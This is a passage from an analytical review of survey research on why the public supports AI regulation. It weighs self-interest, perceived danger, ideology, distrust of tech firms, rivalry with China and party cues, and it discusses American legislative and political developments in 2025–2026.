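The Substituters' motive may not be sociotropic, even though these are beliefs about the economy. A bookkeeper who expects software to take over her work would probably be a Substituter too, and her belief that AI replaces workers describes both the country and her own prospects. To separate the motives, researchers would have to compare Substituters whose own jobs are safe with those whose jobs are not. Magistro's new project should make that comparison possible. It will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months and look at both occupational exposure and people's own sense of risk.

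The Substituters' support for immigration restrictions is hard to explain by AI's effects alone, since keeping immigrants out doesn't stop software from doing anyone's job. They may want to reduce competition for the jobs that remain. Or they may generally want to protect the country from outside forces and see AI as the latest one. In that case, this predisposition would explain both their belief about AI and their support for the restrictions.

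Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) report in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration* that Substituters leaned Republican, while Complementers, a slightly smaller group, leaned Democratic. If heavy regulation appeals most to Substituters, Republicans should want more regulation than Democrats do, but in the 2026 polls Democrats want more. Either the parties' supporters have changed their views since YouGov conducted the interviews in November 2023, or something other than beliefs about jobs now makes Democrats more supportive of regulation.

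In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, the same team, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians to compare attitudes toward the effects of generative AI and offshoring (moving work abroad). Respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in jobs. Most surveys about AI and the economy ask about jobs, so they may overlook a consideration that matters just as much. Sensitivity to prices also doesn't show whether people are concerned for the country or for themselves, because everyone who shops has a personal stake in prices.

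Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. If the scenarios for both offered similar mixtures of jobs and prices, the preference can't come from the economic effects described. It may come from what the words "AI" and "offshoring" evoke. Offshoring gives work to foreigners, and Mansfield and Mutz had already found that feelings about out-groups affect views on trade. Most respondents in 2023 did not associate AI with a particular country.

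### Perceived danger in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on perceived danger. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, with country averages ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

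Each respondent also saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Development by governments and international scope each added only about 3 points.

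The preference for safety was similar for all three uses of AI. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

The 12-point difference understates how much people preferred safety when a safety proposal was paired with an innovation proposal. On average, both proposals had the same objective in three out of seven pairs, so the objective could not affect those choices. The unrounded difference of 12.5 points must come from the other four sevenths of pairs, where it was 12.5 × 7/4, or about 22 points. Safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 61% to 39%. This is a clear win, but a much smaller one than the 80% to 19% for protection over innovation in the Fox News poll, whose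 question gave people nothing else to consider. In the experiment, people could also choose a proposal because of who would make the rules, or because they weren't reading closely (39% failed a demanding attention check). The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Lundgren and Tallberg then examined who agreed most that AI requires regulation. The table shows how much higher or lower each group scored on the seven-point scale, with the other characteristics held constant.

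| Group | Compared with | Difference in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees AI as more of a risk to society | Sees it as more of an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Midpoint between risk and opportunity | Sees it as more of an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High knowledge of AI | Low knowledge of AI | +0.26 |
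| Left | Centre | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Right | Centre | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Professionals and managers | Not in the labour force | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Manual workers | Not in the labour force | −0.09 (not significant) |

Perceived risk has a strong effect by the standards of such surveys, though no stronger than that of education, income or age. In the experiment, people who saw AI as a risk or thought its consequences unpredictable also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. People on the left and right barely differed in the proposals they chose. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that perceptions of risk, unpredictability and personal consequences structure opinion on AI governance more than ideology does.

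The survey can't show whether occupational exposure to AI matters, because it didn't measure exposure. It sorted everyone into four categories, one of them for people outside the labour force. A surgeon and a translator could both count as professionals, although AI threatens their work to very different degrees. The null result for occupation is therefore only limited support for Lundgren and Tallberg's suggestion that worries about job displacement are broadly shared rather than concentrated in certain groups.

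Self-interest also appears elsewhere in the data. The researchers asked respondents whether they expected AI to make them personally better or worse off in each of the three areas, and those who expected to be worse off preferred safety more strongly. People who expect AI to harm society usually expect some harm to themselves, so the two beliefs are hard to separate.

People at the midpoint of the scale supported regulation less than people who saw AI as an opportunity, which is hard to explain if support simply rises with fear. A likelier reason is that some respondents tick the middle box for everything. Others may always tick the right-hand end, which meant more worry on both questions ("always a risk" and "strongly agree" that AI requires regulation). These habits would inflate the link between perceived risk and support for regulation. They can't explain the link between perceived risk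 and the choice of safety proposals, because those proposals appeared on the left or right of the screen at random.

### If AI might kill everyone

In The Center Square's 2025 poll, 33% of voters wanted regulation because they thought AI was a threat to humanity. These voters could be acting from self-interest, group interest or sociotropic concern. If AI killed everyone, each of them would lose their life, their country and every group they belong to, so all three motives are reasons to support the same rules.

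On the narrow definition of self-interest, whether fear of an AI catastrophe counts depends partly on when a person expects it. Someone who expects it in 2030 fears for her own household in the medium term, while someone who expects it in 2090 fears mostly for people who haven't been born.

Even when the fear counts as self-interest, everyone shares the stake, so it can explain why support for regulation is high but not why she supports it and her neighbour does not. Suppose a thousand households drink from one reservoir. They all have the same strong reason to oppose poisoning it, and self-interest might be behind every household's opposition. But a researcher who surveyed them would find no correlation between stake and opposition, because the stake would not vary.

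Beliefs can vary where stakes do not. On a simple calculation, a person's gain from a rule is

gain = p × r × L

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule would remove, and L is what she would lose. Suppose a nurse puts p at 10%, an accountant puts it at 0.1%, and both expect mandatory testing to halve it. By their own estimates, the rule improves the nurse's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and the accountant's by 0.05. Both have a life to lose, but the nurse has a hundred times as much reason to want the rule. People can also agree about p and disagree about r. Someone who thinks companies would cheat on the tests could be terrified of AI and still not care whether testing is mandatory.

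A correlation between perceived danger and support for regulation is therefore compatible with self-interest, concern for others, or any mixture of the two. Lundgren and Tallberg show that beliefs about risk matter, but not whether people are concerned for themselves or for others.

Age offers a rough test, because L varies somewhat with age. A 25-year-old might lose fifty-five years of life and a 75-year-old about twelve. If people mainly wanted to save their own lives, the young should support regulation more than older people who see the same risk. But in the seven-country survey, with perceived risk held constant, older people supported it more, with those over 65 scoring 0.60 points higher than those under 35. This is some evidence against survival as the main motive, but it isn't decisive. Younger people may also expect to gain more from AI, and the question was about risks to "human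 society", which most respondents probably didn't take to mean extinction.

A better test would ask people about an AI disaster that threatened only another continent, which would remove the personal stake but keep the danger. If someone wanted the rules just as much as when the disaster threatened her too, fear for her own survival would not explain her support.

### Where beliefs about danger come from

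Perceived danger could itself result from symbolic predispositions. A retired voter who dislikes billionaires might think AI is dangerous because billionaires own it. If a survey recorded her belief in the danger and her support for regulation, a regression would attribute the support to that belief rather than to the dislike behind it.

Lundgren and Tallberg's regression has exactly this weakness, because it holds perceived risk constant. Suppose that people on the left were 20 points more likely than people in the centre to see AI as a risk, and that seeing it as a risk added 0.63 points of support. Ideology would then add about 0.13 points through perceived risk, none of which would appear in the coefficient for ideology. Their experiment is more reassuring, since they compared the choices of left and right without holding perceived risk constant and still found little difference. But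 they measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Loyalty to a party and dislike of billionaires are different things, and the survey could have missed both. (Some other studies do find that ideology matters.)

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, studied the beliefs themselves, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They fitted a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows connect answers that remain related once the other answers are known. They allowed arrows from politics to opinions about AI but not the reverse. For each pair of answers, they calculated an index of how much the variation in one depends on the other.

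Voting intention had an index of 13.4% for whether people thought AI needs legal requirements, but 0.0% for whether they feared that AI will become uncontrollable. That fear had an index of 87.7% for whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough. Taken at face value, these figures mean that voting intention is unrelated to the fear, and that the fear almost completely determines what people think of the rules.

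However, these indices are too high. Cremaschi and colleagues define them as shares of all the variation in an answer, but their own probabilities imply smaller shares. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, so the variance was 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Support was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else. Even if half the sample had been in the most supportive group and half in the least, the 10-point gap would account for only 0.05² / 0.09, or about 3% of the variation. The published figures are probably shares of only the variation that the network can predict, which is much smaller.

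Of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with about 15% of those who disagreed. But only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether the rules were strict enough. Many people must have been judging a law they had just learned about, and their general feeling about AI would have been the easiest basis for an answer.

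The fear seems to reflect a general like or dislike of AI. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. Whether AI saves time and whether it escapes human control are separate questions, and someone who reasoned about each could easily answer yes to both. A general feeling about AI would explain why the answers are related. This feeling is not a symbolic predisposition in Sears's sense, though, since hardly anyone over 20 can have learned it in childhood.

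The zero for voting intention is the best evidence that fear of AI did not come from party politics, at least in Germany in 2023. It means that any link was too weak to appear in the network. However, the researchers grouped the parties into left, right and other, so Christian Democrat and far-right AfD voters were presumably counted together. Politics did matter for what frightened people wanted done. Among respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, 95% of left-wing voters and 87% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements. Among those who saw it as an opportunity, or as both, the network showed no direct link between voting intention and support for the law.

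Research on trade gives more reason to suspect that predispositions shape beliefs about national effects. *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* describes survey experiments from 2018 to 2022 in which reading about the benefits of trade, such as lower prices or new jobs in productive industries, made Americans more protectionist. The researchers think the information brought up existing worries about jobs and China, particularly among politically engaged Republicans and people who paid little attention. If attitudes toward AI work the same way, a reassuring report about AI safety could frighten people who already distrust AI developers.

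Material position may also shape beliefs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, found systematic differences between the two groups' beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these advantages. People who are doing well may find it easier to believe that AI will turn out well, and they may also know more about it.

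Beliefs about harm are changing too quickly for old loyalties alone to explain the change. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, so much of the increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion. A predisposition that has stayed the same since childhood can't by itself produce a change in eleven months, but it could contribute to one if AI had meanwhile become a symbol of people or companies that Americans already disliked.

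## Ideology, distrust of technology companies, and rivalry with China

Hardly any voters grew up with feelings about AI, so if symbolic predispositions lie behind support for regulating it, AI must remind people of something older. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of how the values behind attitudes to AI differ between social settings, lists scientific progress, surveillance, lost jobs, the authority of experts and concentrated power among the things AI can represent. Someone who associates AI with concentrated power will probably want more regulation than someone who associates it with scientific progress.

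### Values compared with expected benefits

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) seems to have been the first study to compare values directly with self-interest as explanations of support for regulating AI. In May 2021 the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults. They used four questions to measure each of four values: individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without society's help or interference), egalitarianism (support for more equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism. Respondents also placed themselves on a five-point scale from strong liberal to strong conservative.

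The researchers measured self-interest by asking people whether AI would benefit them personally. They also asked whether it would benefit society, and then to what extent it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which values can affect support for regulation directly or by changing how much benefit people expect. The full model accounted for 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the effects of the four values lowered that share by 11.7 percentage points, to 8.4%, while removing the effects of expected benefits on support lowered it by only 1.1 points, to 19.0%.

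These figures are rough. When the researchers removed the effects of expected benefits, the explained variation in support for *using* AI rose from 47% to 77%, which can't happen in an ordinary regression. Removing those effects probably inflated the estimates of others in the model. If the same happened for regulation, 1.1 points is too low.

How much a person expects to benefit from AI is also a poor measure of their stake in regulation, since even daily users would lose little under most proposed rules. The public also distinguished little between benefits to themselves and to society, which makes self-interest hard to separate from concern for society as a whole.

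The values have the same overlap problem as the symbolic racism scales. One of the techno-scepticism statements is that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees has already given a reason to regulate AI. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation, a preference that is itself close to an opinion about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed all four values at once, so it is unclear how much of the 11.7 points comes from techno-scepticism and how much from individualism, which is much closer to political ideology. The liberal–conservative scale stayed in the model, so its effect comes on top of the 11.7 points.

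### The size of government

In that study, conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were less keen on its use, but they also supported government regulation of it less. Older people showed the same pattern. If wariness of AI were all that mattered, both groups should have wanted more regulation. A general reluctance to let the government interfere would explain why conservatives didn't. It would also help explain why the public as a whole favored careful management of AI more than government regulation.

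Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in Toronto in the summer of 2023. They surveyed about 5,400 residents on whether they supported the use of AI and whether it should be encouraged or restricted. Many gave mixed answers, with 61% supporting its use but 47% wanting it restricted and only 38% wanting it encouraged. Conservative voters seem to dislike restrictions more than they like the technology. Their support for using AI was about average, but they were 0.15 standard deviations above average in wanting it encouraged rather than restricted.

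Ideology had a small effect, though. Respondents who were one standard deviation further to the right were 0.08 standard deviations more in favour of encouraging AI. The survey was also open to volunteers, only a tenth of whom had voted Conservative, although the party had just won a third of the national vote.

Dislike of government doesn't seem to be a firm barrier to supporting AI regulation, even among American Republicans. In the Maryland survey, 79% of Republicans wanted a new federal agency for AI, although supporters of small government would be expected to oppose one. Republicans might have answered differently if they had been told about the agency's cost or the burden on business.

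In Britain, views on the size of government seem to matter even less. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found equally high support for regulating AI on the left and the right, although they had expected people on the right to favour deregulation. They suggest that income and digital skills may matter more than political orientation.

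### Police, welfare and cancer scans

Left and right in Britain did disagree about some uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues asked people how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses, and subtracted each person's concern from their perceived benefit to give a score from −3 to +3. They compared the most right-wing third of respondents with the most left-wing third, and the most authoritarian third with the most libertarian third. A positive number in the table means that the right-wing or authoritarian group viewed the use more favourably.

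| Use of AI | Right minus left | Authoritarian minus libertarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition in policing | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Judging whether a borrower will repay | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Detecting cancer risk from scans | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large language models | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.1 | −0.3 |
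| Driverless cars | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The largest gaps are over welfare and the police, which divided people long before AI. The groups barely differ over cancer scans, which have no such history. Symbolic politics predicts this pattern because, on that theory, people judge the software by the feelings they already associate with the word "welfare." The American study found the same kind of reversal, with conservatives less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predicting crime and in autonomous weapons.

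Most left–right differences in Britain remained after controls for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills, but they were fairly weak. The left and right differed more in their concerns than in the benefits they saw. For example, about the same share of each saw mental health chatbots as beneficial (36% of the left and 35% of the right), but 68% of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right.

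Besides symbols, self-interest or group interest could explain some of these views. Facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 39% of the public as a whole, and research has found such systems biased against ethnic minorities. In any case, a law about police use of AI would probably divide left and right more than a law requiring companies to test their most powerful models.

### Distrust of large companies and the rich

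Distrust of technology companies is common in both American parties. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California. 71% said they did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is best for society in developing data centres, as did most Republicans and most daily AI users. The survey also found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

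The USC researchers call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation, but it may not be purely symbolic. The question was about data centres, so someone could distrust the companies because she blames them for her electricity bill. A question about trust in banks or drug companies would help show whether her distrust is more general.

Many of the same people distrust the government. In the USC survey, 59% did not trust the national government at all on data centres, and 76% wanted it to do more about AI. At least 35% of the sample (59 + 76 − 100) must therefore have distrusted the government and still wanted it to do more. They may see the government as the only body strong enough to restrain the companies, or they may have been complaining about the government in both answers.

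The Toronto study suggests that people at both ends of politics are warier of AI than people in the middle. Voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party and the right-wing populist People's Party were less supportive of AI than average, while voters for the centre-left Liberals were more supportive. Mansell and colleagues think populist voters on both sides may worry more about losing jobs to automation. Distrust of elites would explain the pattern equally well. But only 76 people in the sample had voted for the People's Party, so the result for its voters is uncertain.

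Distrust may affect opinions about who should make the rules more than opinions about whether to have any. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and general support for regulation, but people who trusted the firms had a weaker preference for rules made by governments over rules made by the firms. Distrust could even reduce support for a particular bill if voters think the companies wrote it to keep out competitors.

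### Rivalry with China

National pride can make people less supportive of regulation if they see AI as a race. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans said that being the leader in AI is important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of Americans rated competing with China as highly important for the government, compared with eight in ten for human control over AI.

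*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

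A voter may believe that AI could kill everyone and still oppose an American slowdown, because she thinks China would build the same systems a year later and the danger would be almost unchanged. She would see drawbacks to slowing down alone and no benefit, but she might support a treaty that slowed both countries. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many Americans would rather risk extinction than lose to China.

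Other polls found much less hesitation:

- In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks to the United States. Two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% put speed first.
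- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

The wording explains part of the difference. Fox News described the careful option as protecting the country, so a patriotic voter could choose either answer. Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, and a slower pace is easier to accept than defeat by a rival. Change Research did mention losing the lead and still found a majority for stricter rules, so mentioning it doesn't always divide people evenly. Perhaps respondents thought "stricter rules" would sacrifice less than "slowing down". Opinion may also have shifted between April and September, as President Trump argued that a slowdown would help China.

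In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said, before China was mentioned, that they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The project concluded that the threat of China taking the lead in AI can soften support for limits, although those who wanted rapid development remained a minority.

Concern about rivalry with China isn't always symbolic either. A voter may have a sociotropic concern that a Chinese lead would eliminate American jobs or cause the United States to lose a war. Researchers could test this by replacing China with Britain in the survey question. If she would accept falling behind Britain and losing the same jobs, her objection must be to China itself.

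National feeling also affects whether people want national or international AI rules. In the seven-country survey, people who wanted their country to cooperate with others even at some cost to its sovereignty preferred international rules. People who put sovereignty first had almost no preference between the two. A patriotic voter could therefore dislike a treaty on AI and still support strict national rules.

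### Human worth

There is much less evidence about religious and moral ideas of human worth. Sippy and colleagues mention an argument that AI threatens people's values as well as their jobs, by challenging human uniqueness and autonomy. Such concerns would probably increase support for regulation, but mainly for rules about what machines may replace. For example, a law requiring companies to test their chatbots would not satisfy someone who believes that only a human being should comfort the dying.

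The British figures are only weak evidence that concern for human dignity shapes these attitudes. People with authoritarian views, who tend to be more traditional, were cooler than libertarians towards robotic care assistants, which might reflect a belief that care should come from people. But they were cooler still towards driverless cars, which raise no obvious question of human dignity, and slightly warmer towards mental health chatbots, which do raise one. Eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, but they could be thinking of human dignity or simply of safety.

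A better question would rule out practical objections. Suppose a robot could look after a woman's elderly mother as safely, cheaply and attentively as a nurse. If the woman still wanted a law requiring a human carer, neither risk nor cost would explain her view, though concern for nurses' jobs might.

### Why ideology mattered in some studies and not others

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that ideology affected support for regulation, while Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between left, centre and right. Both findings can be correct because the researchers asked different people different questions.

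The American survey asked whether AI should be "regulated by the government". The seven-country survey asked whether AI "requires regulation", without saying by whom, so a conservative who dislikes government could agree while thinking of an industry body. This difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, because left and right still differed only modestly when Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment offered a choice between rules made by governments and rules made by technology firms.

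The two studies also measured ideology differently. In the United States, people who call themselves conservative are expressing which political side they are on, as well as which policies they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only about economic policy. A Republican who wants the government to do more for the poor might count as conservative in the American study and as left-wing or centrist in theirs.

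Combining countries can hide a large effect in one of them. Only about a seventh of the respondents in the seven-country survey were American. With other characteristics held constant, people on the left scored 0.13 points higher than people on the right on the seven-point scale of support for regulation. If the whole difference came from the United States, the American left and right would differ by roughly 0.13 × 7, or 0.9 points, which is more than the effect of seeing AI as a risk. The pooled result doesn't rule out a gap that large, though nothing shows that it exists. Pooling could also hide a large effect of distrust of technology firms in one country, since Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by the firms while Americans preferred government rules.

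*Conditional Values* makes the related point that the values that characterise a society need not be the ones that divide its supporters of AI from its opponents. A country might be unusually proud of its technology, for example, while its citizens disagree about AI mainly because some trust the state and others don't. Using a single ideology score for seven countries means assuming that left and right mean much the same thing for AI in Brazil, China and Germany. The British finding of equal support on left and right suggests that the terms don't mean the same thing even in Britain and the United States.

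### How the description of a bill could matter

These predispositions can conflict within one person, so the way a bill is described can change their opinion of it without changing their values. A Republican who owns a hardware shop might distrust both Washington and the technology billionaires, want America to stay ahead of China, and think that some decisions belong to human beings. She would probably like a bill in Congress that required a licence to develop the most powerful AI systems if she heard that it would stop billionaires from gambling with people's lives. She probably wouldn't like it if she heard that it would create a federal permit office and give China a two-year lead.

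The bill's sponsors could also amend it. Letting independent auditors do the testing instead of a new agency would weaken the complaint about big government. Requiring Chinese companies to pass the same tests before selling their models in the United States would partly answer the complaint about China. But neither change would help much if the voter never heard about it. Few voters read bills, so what she thinks this one is about will depend largely on who describes it to her.

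## Party cues and whether AI regulation becomes partisan

A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. Voters who never read a bill can still pick up these cues, for example by learning that the president opposes it or that a senator they dislike wrote it. If Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides on AI rules and their supporters followed them, the two groups of supporters would move further apart on the issue, which is called polarisation, and the shared majority for regulation could break up.

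*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, explains how an issue comes to divide the public along party lines. Party leaders take opposing positions, and journalists report them. People who follow politics are more likely to hear these messages and to know which party each one comes from, so they accept their own party's and resist the other's. People who pay little attention miss most of the messages and may accept one from the other party without noticing its source. Survey respondents answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and for attentive partisans, most of these will have come from their own party.

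Suppose 70% of every group support a law requiring a licence to develop the most powerful AI, and Republican leaders then campaign against it. The table uses invented figures for how many supporters hear the campaign and how many of those it persuades.

| Group | Hear the campaign | Accept it if they hear it | Support afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive Republicans | 80% | 50% | 42% |
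| Inattentive Republicans | 20% | 50% | 63% |
| Attentive Democrats | 80% | 10% | 64% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 20% | 30% | 66% |

The parties are now 22 points apart among people who follow politics, but only 3 points apart among people who don't. A poll that combined both groups would understate the division among those who follow politics.

By contrast, Zaller found that when the leaders of both parties agree on a policy, attentive people in both parties support it most, because they have heard the most arguments for it. Verasight's finding that support for significant AI regulation rises with political engagement fits this pattern. But the figure combines the parties, so engaged Democrats could account for most of the rise.

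Following a party cue usually counts as symbolic politics, since party loyalty is the standard symbolic predisposition. But it can also be a quick way for people to protect their own interests. A bookkeeper who trusts the Democrats to protect workers might copy their position because she has no time to work out what a bill would do to her job.

Climate change is the usual example of an issue that became partisan. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In the meantime, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto climate treaty, and Al Gore, his Democratic opponent in 2000, became the best-known campaigner against warming. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that concern rose with education among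 Democrats but not among Republicans. Zaller's model predicts this if educated people hear more of what their own party says.

### What divided state legislators

American state legislators had to take positions on AI before most voters had thought about it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also traced AI laws from 2019 to 2022 through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four possible triggers of partisanship: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which policy area the issue ends up in.

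In the survey, legislators from both parties agreed on general aims. 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about means. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and only 38% chose formal government regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. They also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes. For instance, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits. The parties differed little on driverless cars, where the figures were 28% and 31%.

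The sample includes only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a difference between the parties has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the parties could still differ by ten points or more on questions where the researchers report no significant difference.

A 2019 Idaho bill shows how redefining a problem can avoid a fight. The bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but some legislators denied that racial bias existed. The Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The bill passed unanimously.

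In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required companies to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their interview videos and to ask for their consent. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it contained no means of enforcement. The amendment changed both the policy tool, from notice and consent to reporting, and the subject, from privacy to racial bias, so the disagreement may not have been over the tool.

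Two Colorado laws suggest that strictness matters less to partisan division than one might expect. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing software for discrimination and report the results, again without enforcement. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. This rule was stricter but won more Republican votes. Six academics testified for it, and only a trade association and one developer testified against it.

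The two Colorado bills differed in the problem, the witnesses and the policy area, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The study also covers only bills that became law. If partisan conflict killed other AI bills, the study missed the cases in which the triggers were strongest.

Material stakes were easier to see among these organised groups than they usually are among voters. A trade association of bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because software that recommended releasing defendants without bail threatened its members' business. Jacobson and colleagues think that industries threatened by AI can persuade Republican legislators to support regulation. So a party's position, which its voters may adopt out of loyalty, can originate in a company's material interest.

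By these criteria, AI safety regulation has mixed prospects. Loss of control over an AI system is a new problem on which neither party has a traditional position, and that should make agreement easier. But licensing developers and creating a new agency revive the old argument about the size of government. Support for building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI was 31 points lower among Republican legislators than among Democratic ones. Still, most Republican voters in the Maryland survey wanted a new agency, so either they hadn't heard this objection from their politicians or they didn't share it.

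Party differences among voters don't always match those among legislators. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which, among the public, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, the reverse of the pattern among legislators.

Legislators may also agree less than their votes suggest. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans accept a light rule because it implicitly approves the technology and heads off stricter rules, while some Democrats accept it as a first step towards stricter rules. They call this a pseudo-consensus and expect it to weaken as bills become more demanding and AI developers lobby more effectively.

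### What party leaders did in 2025 and 2026

Republican leaders gave a fairly clear cue in early 2025. At an international summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI Safety" but to talk about opportunity. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The fight over state laws made the Republican position less clear. Federal pre-emption would stop states from making their own AI rules. Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* that Republican leaders twice tried to add pre-emption to must-pass bills and failed both times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one version. President Trump then signed an executive order telling officials, including his AI adviser David Sacks, to propose a national framework that would burden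 AI companies as little as possible.

Sacks, an investor in AI, wants to remove rules that slow American companies down. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has said that AI works against "the working man" and helps to install a rich elite. Another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, released a large bill whose title spells out "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The name is a party cue, because a Republican voter who knew nothing else about the bill might reasonably conclude that the president approved of it.

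In September 2026 Trump gave two cues that are hard to reconcile. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes his approach in mid-September as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that he was attacking "doomers" online. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A Republican could take the accord to mean that AI safety matters after all, or that the companies are handling it and no law is needed.

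The Democrats had no single position either. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By November Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Rothschild found that Democrats stressed the urgency of the issue but did not agree on what to do. A Democratic voter who wants to follow the party on AI could therefore support anything from a total ban to new rules on data centres.

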